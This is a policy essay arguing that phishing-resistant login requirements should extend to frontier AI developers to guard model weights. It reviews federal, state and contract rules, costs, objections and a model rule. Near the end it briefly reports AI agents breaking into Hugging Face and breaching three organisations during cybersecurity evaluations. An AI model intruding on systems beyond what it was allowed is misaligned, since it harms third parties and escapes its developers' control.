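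Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted stricter protections, with more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to model weights, and another limits how fast data can leave its systems. An attacker who phished one engineer would need to fool a second, and would then have trouble moving the weights out. These controls don't replace phishing-resistant login, because an attacker who can relay one employee's login code may be able to relay a second employee's.

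Both are companies' descriptions of their own security, and they remain unverified until someone outside the company checks them and publishes the result. They are still useful because they are specific enough for an auditor to test, and because a company that repeated a false one in its framework could face legal trouble under SB 53.

There is little independent information on current practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Such a developer would fall short of SL2, which permits weights only on servers, even if every employee had a security key. The key protects the login to a central system, but a thief who steals the laptop or infects it with malware may not need to log in to that system.

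The speaker then gives a personal estimate, noting that the information is "of course not publicly stated anywhere". Outsiders can read the inspector general's yearly rating of a federal agency's identity controls, but no equivalent public scorecard rates AI companies against RAND's levels.

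## Could the mandate be extended to frontier AI developers?

OMB could not extend M-22-09 to AI developers just by amending it, because OMB's authority covers federal agencies, not private companies. FISMA also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf (GAO, *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data*, 2026), but not the servers a developer uses to train models for its own business.

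A wider rule would need another legal basis. Congress or a state could pass a law, the federal government could write the rule into its contracts, or developers could accept it in a voluntary code. Contracts are the best place to start, because the government already uses them to require phishing-resistant logins from some AI companies.

### The login rule in FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for use by agencies. OMB set it up in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the General Services Administration now runs it. In July 2024 OMB told agencies to make sure their contracts require cloud providers to comply, so FedRAMP's rules bind a company through the contract it signs.

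FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* states that MFA "must be phishing-resistant" for both ordinary and administrator accounts. The rule covers "organizational users", meaning the provider's employees and others with similar access. It refers to current CISA guidance, which treats six-digit codes and number matching as vulnerable to phishing. FedRAMP has also proposed a note that names both methods, which would make it harder for a provider to claim that either complies.

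One FedRAMP control is stricter than M-22-09 because it requires one factor to come from a device separate from the computer used to log in. A plug-in security key meets this requirement more clearly than a chip built into a laptop.

FedRAMP is moving providers to a faster process called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. For 20x, an earlier version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required phishing-resistant MFA "for all user authentication". Since June 2026, *Identity and Access Management* (2026) has called for secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with phishing-resistant MFA.

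The new wording leaves some room for argument, because a passwordless login can still be phishable. For example, if staff log in by typing a username and approving a prompt on their phone, they have no password to steal, but a look-alike site can still trigger the prompt. FedRAMP lists its older controls alongside the new wording, and those still require phishing resistance, so an assessor would have grounds to reject this login.

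### Which copies of the weights FedRAMP covers

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that FedRAMP had authorised ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, through which other companies' software uses its models. The authorisation is at the Moderate level, for systems where a breach would do serious harm, and gave agencies access to models including GPT-5.5. OpenAI had to supply evidence on the 20x security indicators, including the one on logins. At least part of one frontier developer's systems has therefore been through a federal check that covers phishing-resistant login.

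The FedRAMP assessment has a narrow purpose. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider decides which of its systems meet the test and documents the decision.

Consider a developer that keeps the same weights in three places:

- servers that answer federal users
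- servers that answer commercial customers
- the research cluster where its staff trained the model.

The first clearly falls within FedRAMP's scope. The second may not, because a developer can run its government service separately. For example, API customers who need FedRAMP compliance must send their requests to a designated government address, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

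The research cluster is the hardest system to place inside or outside a FedRAMP assessment. A thief who copied the weights from it would learn nothing about federal customers, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. A draft boundary policy that FedRAMP released for comment also gave development environments and corporate email as examples of services that may fall outside the assessment. But an intruder who altered the weights before release could change the answers federal users receive, so an assessor might include the cluster. Leaving it out could also expose the weights to theft, because a thief needs only one copy and would choose the least protected.

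The fast track for AI services doesn't close this gap either. FedRAMP (2025) requires qualifying services to offer features such as single sign-on and to keep customers' data separate. The only criterion that mentions models protects what a model learns from a customer's data, and none covers theft of the developer's weights.

Agencies also don't always check what providers send them. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. In some cases they had not reviewed the provider's security reports. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it suggests that if a contract includes a login rule, someone outside the agency needs to test whether the provider follows it.

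OMB could tell agencies to buy AI services only from developers that protect every copy of the model's weights with phishing-resistant logins. This would take FedRAMP beyond its purpose of protecting federal data, and a company might challenge a contract term that governs systems with no connection to the contract. Biden's 2021 order set some precedent for a wider reach by telling NIST to include MFA across software suppliers' own businesses in its guidance.

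### The Pentagon's framework for AI suppliers

The Defense Department is so far the only buyer with an instruction from Congress that expressly covers model weights. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly defence policy act, directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework covers the AI system and the components used to develop it, including source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". It applies to any company that contracts with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system.

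Under that definition, a developer that sold a model to the Pentagon might have to protect the copy on its own research cluster. The framework must address theft and tampering and prioritize the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

Section 1513 doesn't mention MFA, but it requires the Secretary to draw where feasible on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes the login guidelines that rank phishing-resistant methods highest. The section mentions insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce, although the framework may go further. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

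The main weakness is timing, because Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. The framework must extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department uses to check contractors' security. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department did not finish it until autumn 2025.

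CMMC may also provide less independent checking than its name suggests. The department has suspended the move to mandatory outside assessments, according to Elevate Consult's *AI Framework for CMMC*, so contractors at the level concerned must assess themselves against 110 NIST requirements. Elevate Consult sells help with compliance, but its account is plausible. It also identifies a real deterrent, since a contractor that submits a false score can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that deceive it.

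### Statutes, states and voluntary codes

Contracts can't bind a developer that doesn't want federal business. A statute could cover every large developer, name a regulator and set penalties. It would need a majority in Congress, but a narrow login rule could be added to a larger bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe the annual defence act as one of the few "must-pass" bills, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Most such provisions govern what the Pentagon does, so a duty on private developers would be a bigger step.

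A state could act sooner. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't specify a login method. With a small amendment, the legislature could require them to state whether any account with access to weights accepts a phishable login, and the attorney general could hold a company to its answer. However, rules from several states could conflict, and Congress could override them.

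A code of practice would be the easiest to write. The European code's drafters could add "phishing-resistant" before "multi-factor authentication", and the companies that signed the White House accord could adopt the same term at their standards meetings. But a developer can leave a voluntary code or decline to sign it.

Contracts are the best first step because agencies can enforce them now and the wording already exists. Of these routes, only a statute would bind all American developers to the same rule, and experience with contracts would help Congress write the statute.

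### MFA rules for private companies

American regulators already tell some private companies how their staff must log in. The most detailed rule comes from the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. The rule originally required MFA for remote access. The department amended it in 2023, and since 1 November 2025 companies have had to use MFA for everyone who accesses any of their information systems.

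*Section 500.12* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires companies that qualify for a limited exemption to use MFA in fewer situations, including remote access to their own systems and to outside applications. Other companies can use a substitute control if their chief information security officer approves it. InsureReinsure (2026) adds that they must document these substitutes carefully, and that the department expects them to enforce MFA on every system, not just buy the software.

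The regulation is broad, but it doesn't require phishing-resistant MFA. It lets each company choose its type of MFA, according to JD Supra's *New York publishes FAQs on enhanced multi-factor authentication rules*. The department accepts push approvals but warns that they are vulnerable to phishing and push fatigue. Its guidance recommends number matching and limits on repeated prompts, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026).

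The same guidance has two other good provisions. A company may rely on single sign-on only if staff cannot bypass it through an old login page or by going directly to the application. A company also remains responsible for its email and documents when another company hosts them. Many AI developers rent servers, so a rule for them would need the same principle.

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. It also requires MFA for anyone who accesses an information system, unless the person in charge of the company's security approves equivalent or stronger controls in writing. The rule defines MFA as the use of at least two of the three types of factor, so a password with a text-message code satisfies it.

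| | Who it binds | Phishing resistance | Exceptions | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-22-09 | Federal agencies | Required for staff, contractors and partners | Procedures for emergencies and lost credentials | Agencies' own reports and inspectors general |
| FedRAMP | Cloud providers that serve agencies | Required for the provider's staff, within the assessed scope | Provider decides what falls within scope | Assessment before approval, then monitoring |
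| New York's regulation | State-supervised financial companies | Not required | Security chief can approve substitutes; narrower duty for some companies | Yearly certification to the regulator |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Non-bank financial companies | Not required | Security lead can approve equivalent controls in writing | FTC investigation |

New York's enforcement is the most useful model for AI developers. Companies had to certify their 2025 compliance by 15 April 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's new MFA guidance* (2026). MFA violations are among the most common charges in the department's cybersecurity cases, according to Mayer Brown. Steptoe's *Final NYDFS Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect* mentions a 2025 settlement with a $2 million penalty for alleged violations of the wider regulation. Federal agencies that missed OMB's deadline faced no comparable penalty.

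These rules show that a legislature or regulator can impose company-wide login requirements on private businesses. A rule for AI developers would cover fewer companies than New York's, but it would need a stricter standard because text codes and push prompts can't stop the attackers most likely to want a model's weights.

### What a mandate would cost

Most of the cost of security keys is staff time. The basic calculation is

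cost = N × (k × p + h × w)

where N is the number of staff, k the number of keys each person gets, p the price of a key, h the hours each person spends on setup and training, and w the cost of an hour of work.

Suppose a developer gives each of its 5,000 staff two $50 security keys, and each person spends two hours switching to them, at $150 an hour. The total cost is 5,000 × ($100 + $300), or $2 million.

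These inputs are assumptions. Google's staff had about two keys each by 2016. The price allows for better models than the basic key that KrebsOnSecurity priced at $20 in 2018. The hourly figure is a rough allowance for highly paid staff and their overheads.

| Change to the example | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million |
| Keys cost $20 | $1.7 million |
| Each person spends eight hours on the change | $6.5 million |
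| Ten engineers also work full time for a year on old applications (2,000 hours each) | $5.0 million |
| Developer has 500 staff | $0.2 million |

The price of keys hardly affects the result, which depends on how much work the change causes. That in turn depends on how many applications can't use a central login service. If a fifth of the staff left and were replaced each year, equipping the newcomers would cost another $400,000 a year. Against these costs, Google found that keys reduced the time its support staff spent on login problems.

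To judge whether $2 million is worth spending, compare it with the loss it might prevent. The rule pays for itself if

d × L > cost

where L is the loss from one theft of weights and d is the amount by which the rule reduces the chance of a theft over the life of the keys. RAND reported that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. If a theft did that much damage, the rule would have to reduce the chance of one by 2.6 percentage points. At Gemini Ultra's cost of nearly $200 million, one point would be enough.

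Training cost is a poor measure of the damage, though. The developer still has its model after a theft, so its own loss might be much smaller than that, while the loss to everyone else could be far larger if a criminal group or hostile government ran the model without the developer's safeguards.

### The case for a rule

That difference between private and public losses is the main argument for a mandate. A developer deciding how much to spend on login security has strong reason to consider lost sales and embarrassment, but less reason to consider harm to people who never used its products. Most companies would probably buy the keys at this price even without a mandate. They may be slower to fix systems that are harder to convert, such as an old research tool that still accepts a password, because the inconvenience falls on their own engineers.

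The method also works against a common attack, as the Cloudflare case suggests, provided that the account accepts no weaker login.

AI developers also face fewer of the obstacles that delayed federal agencies. The Department of Agriculture has more than 130,000 employees, including seasonal workers who couldn't get a smart card. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded in 2015 or later, so they have had less time to accumulate programs that can't accept a modern login. Google is much older and larger, but it has required security keys since 2017. A developer can also buy any keys it likes without having to fit them into the PIV system.

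Research computing will still cause some trouble. Engineers often control servers by typing commands or running scripts, and may use keys or tokens stored in files. OMB told agencies that their identity systems should support logins from the command line and scripts. A rule for AI developers should require this, because the engineers who work this way are likely to include those who can access the model weights.

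### Objections and replies

Frontier developers may have largely made the change already. Google announced its requirement years ago, and OpenAI has been through a FedRAMP assessment. Sceptics might therefore argue that a mandate would add only paperwork. But a developer that has already equipped its staff would also avoid most of the $2 million cost, leaving the expense of proving that no phishable logins remain.

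That proof matters because a company can require keys in general and still have gaps. NASA had installed card readers on most of its desktops, but almost everyone still used passwords. Nobody outside the AI companies can currently tell whether they have similar gaps. If independent tests found no gaps at any developer, the rule would help only by preventing backsliding and covering new companies.

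Another objection is that security rules become outdated. OMB had to order agencies to drop old password rules that had led people to choose weaker passwords. A law that named FIDO2 might force companies to keep using it after something better became available.

A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring phishing resistance instead of a specific product. NIST's definition covers both PIV and FIDO2, and could cover methods not yet invented. Regulators can also change guidance more quickly than rules. New York's regulator published its MFA guidance on 10 December 2025 and revised two of the answers early the next year.

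FedRAMP's rule refers to current CISA guidance. This keeps the rule short, but it lets CISA change companies' duties without changing the rule, and the linked fact sheet dates from 2022. A statute should therefore define phishing-resistant MFA and require a regulator to review the definition every few years.

The third worry is box-ticking. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* notes that some defence contractors accepted earlier security clauses without putting in the time and resources to understand and comply with them. An AI company could likewise publish a policy on security keys while leaving exceptions in place. Staff who assemble evidence for auditors also have less time to look for intruders.

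However, a login rule is easier to test than most security requirements. A tester can try to log in to an application with a volunteer's username, password and six-digit code, and the attempt either works or fails. This takes much less paperwork than assessing all 110 requirements in CMMC. The objection therefore supports a short rule with a practical test more than it supports having no rule.

The last objection is that the rule can't stop some threats, such as an insider who is entitled to open the weights and so has a valid key. Limits on how much data each person can copy matter more in that case. RAND treats those limits as a separate, more demanding level of protection.

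Software agents present a newer version of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), a group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported. Security keys for staff would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents were running on the developers' own instructions and didn't need to impersonate an employee.

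Ordinary use of agents also weakens the link between a login and the person behind it. An employee might touch her security key in the morning and then let an agent work in her browser all day. The agent acts within her session, so the site can't distinguish its actions from hers.

Programs also have accounts, and nobody is there to touch a security key when they log in. FedRAMP treats these accounts separately and requires "appropriately secure" methods for them. Teleport, which sells access software, reports that the security assessor Coalfire saw logins between machines as the most consistent gap in preparations for 20x. Common failures included access keys that never change and tokens that never expire. Teleport benefits from drawing attention to this gap, but Coalfire's observation fits GAO's finding that several agencies hadn't fully identified the people and programs using their systems.

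A rule on staff logins would make it harder for an outsider to get in by deceiving an employee, but developers and regulators would need other measures for insiders, agents and software flaws. A company or politician might wrongly treat the login rule as sufficient, so its text should state which threats it covers.

### A model rule

M-22-09 provides a good starting point, but its definition of phishing resistance needs a small repair, because read literally it fits PIV cards poorly. A clearer rule for developers would be:

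*A covered developer must not accept, for any routine login by staff, contractors or partners, a method that lets someone operating a fake site log in with what the user enters, approves or signs there.*

The other provisions could follow M-22-09's structure while correcting problems that agencies encountered.

| Part | Proposed rule | Federal lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Companies that have trained a model above a set amount of computing power and keep its weights private; anyone who stores a copy for them | Agencies could define their "partners" narrowly |
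| Accounts | Every staff application, including email and command-line tools; a fresh touch of the key before reaching weights | Staff used cards for the network but passwords for the applications behind it |
| Banned methods | Passwords alone; codes by text, call or app; push approvals, with or without number matching | NASA installed card readers but left passwords working |
| Recovery | A second key from the first day; an in-person check before replacing both keys of anyone who can reach weights | USDA gave passwords to staff without cards |
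| Exceptions | A named executive approves each one in writing for up to 90 days; the company reports the total | The Education Department exempted all 48 new users in an audit sample |
| Deadline | 90 days for administrators and access to weights; one year for everything else | OMB allowed 32 months and set no interim date for staff logins |
| Proof | A yearly outside test, a published result and a certification by the chief executive | OMB has published no figure for phishing-resistant logins |

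A revenue threshold for coverage, such as California's $500 million test, would be easy to check, but it would leave out a well-funded company that had trained a powerful model and not yet sold much. A computing threshold would cover that company, but it would also cover more developers each year as training gets cheaper, so the regulator would need to raise it periodically. The rule should protect a model's weights until the developer publishes them for anyone to download, after which guarding them against copying serves no purpose.

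The rule covers email as well as weights because intruders rarely begin at their final target. An intruder might read an engineer's email to learn how the training cluster works, then use her account to send a convincing request to a colleague. Limiting the rule to accounts that can open the weights would cut the cost from $2 million to $200,000 for a developer where 500 of the 5,000 staff have such accounts. This is a reasonable first stage, and the 90-day deadline would apply to that group.

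OMB accepted live video as an alternative to meeting in person when someone needs to recover an account. A developer should be more cautious about accounts that can reach model weights, since software that imitates a person's face and voice has improved since 2022. A remote employee who lost both keys might have to visit an office or wait for a trusted colleague to check her identity. This would be inconvenient, but it should rarely happen.

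The 90-day limit on exceptions brings back the approval and review rule that OMB dropped from its draft strategy. New York's regulation also puts a named official in charge of approving substitutes. Reporting the number of exceptions would let a regulator see whether temporary exceptions were becoming routine.

A one-year deadline is short compared with OMB's, but the companies are smaller and have already met tight federal timetables. To qualify for FedRAMP's fast track, an AI service had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. During the 2015 Cybersecurity Sprint, large agencies made rapid progress in 30 days when the White House paid attention.

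To verify compliance, an outside tester would try to log in to every staff application with phishable methods, including through account recovery pages. If the tester got into 12 of a developer's 400 applications, the developer would publish that 97% passed and give the regulator a confidential list of the 12 that failed. The percentage would let outsiders compare one year with the next while revealing little that helps an attacker. A second percentage for systems that can access model weights would keep a good overall score from hiding the most serious failures.

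The penalty for missing the deadline should be large enough to influence whether a company complies on time. A single $2 million fine, the size of the New York settlement, would only equal the cost of compliance in the example, so a company that thought it had an even chance of getting caught might save money by waiting. A fine that grew each month would remove that advantage. If the rule were a contract term, the government could instead suspend purchases, and a false certification could expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act.

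Software accounts need a separate clause, because a program can't touch a security key. The developer would keep a list of these accounts, make an employee responsible for each, and replace permanent passwords and access keys with credentials that expire within hours. An AI agent that works on an employee's behalf should have its own account with narrower permissions than hers, so that her login doesn't automatically give it access to the model weights.
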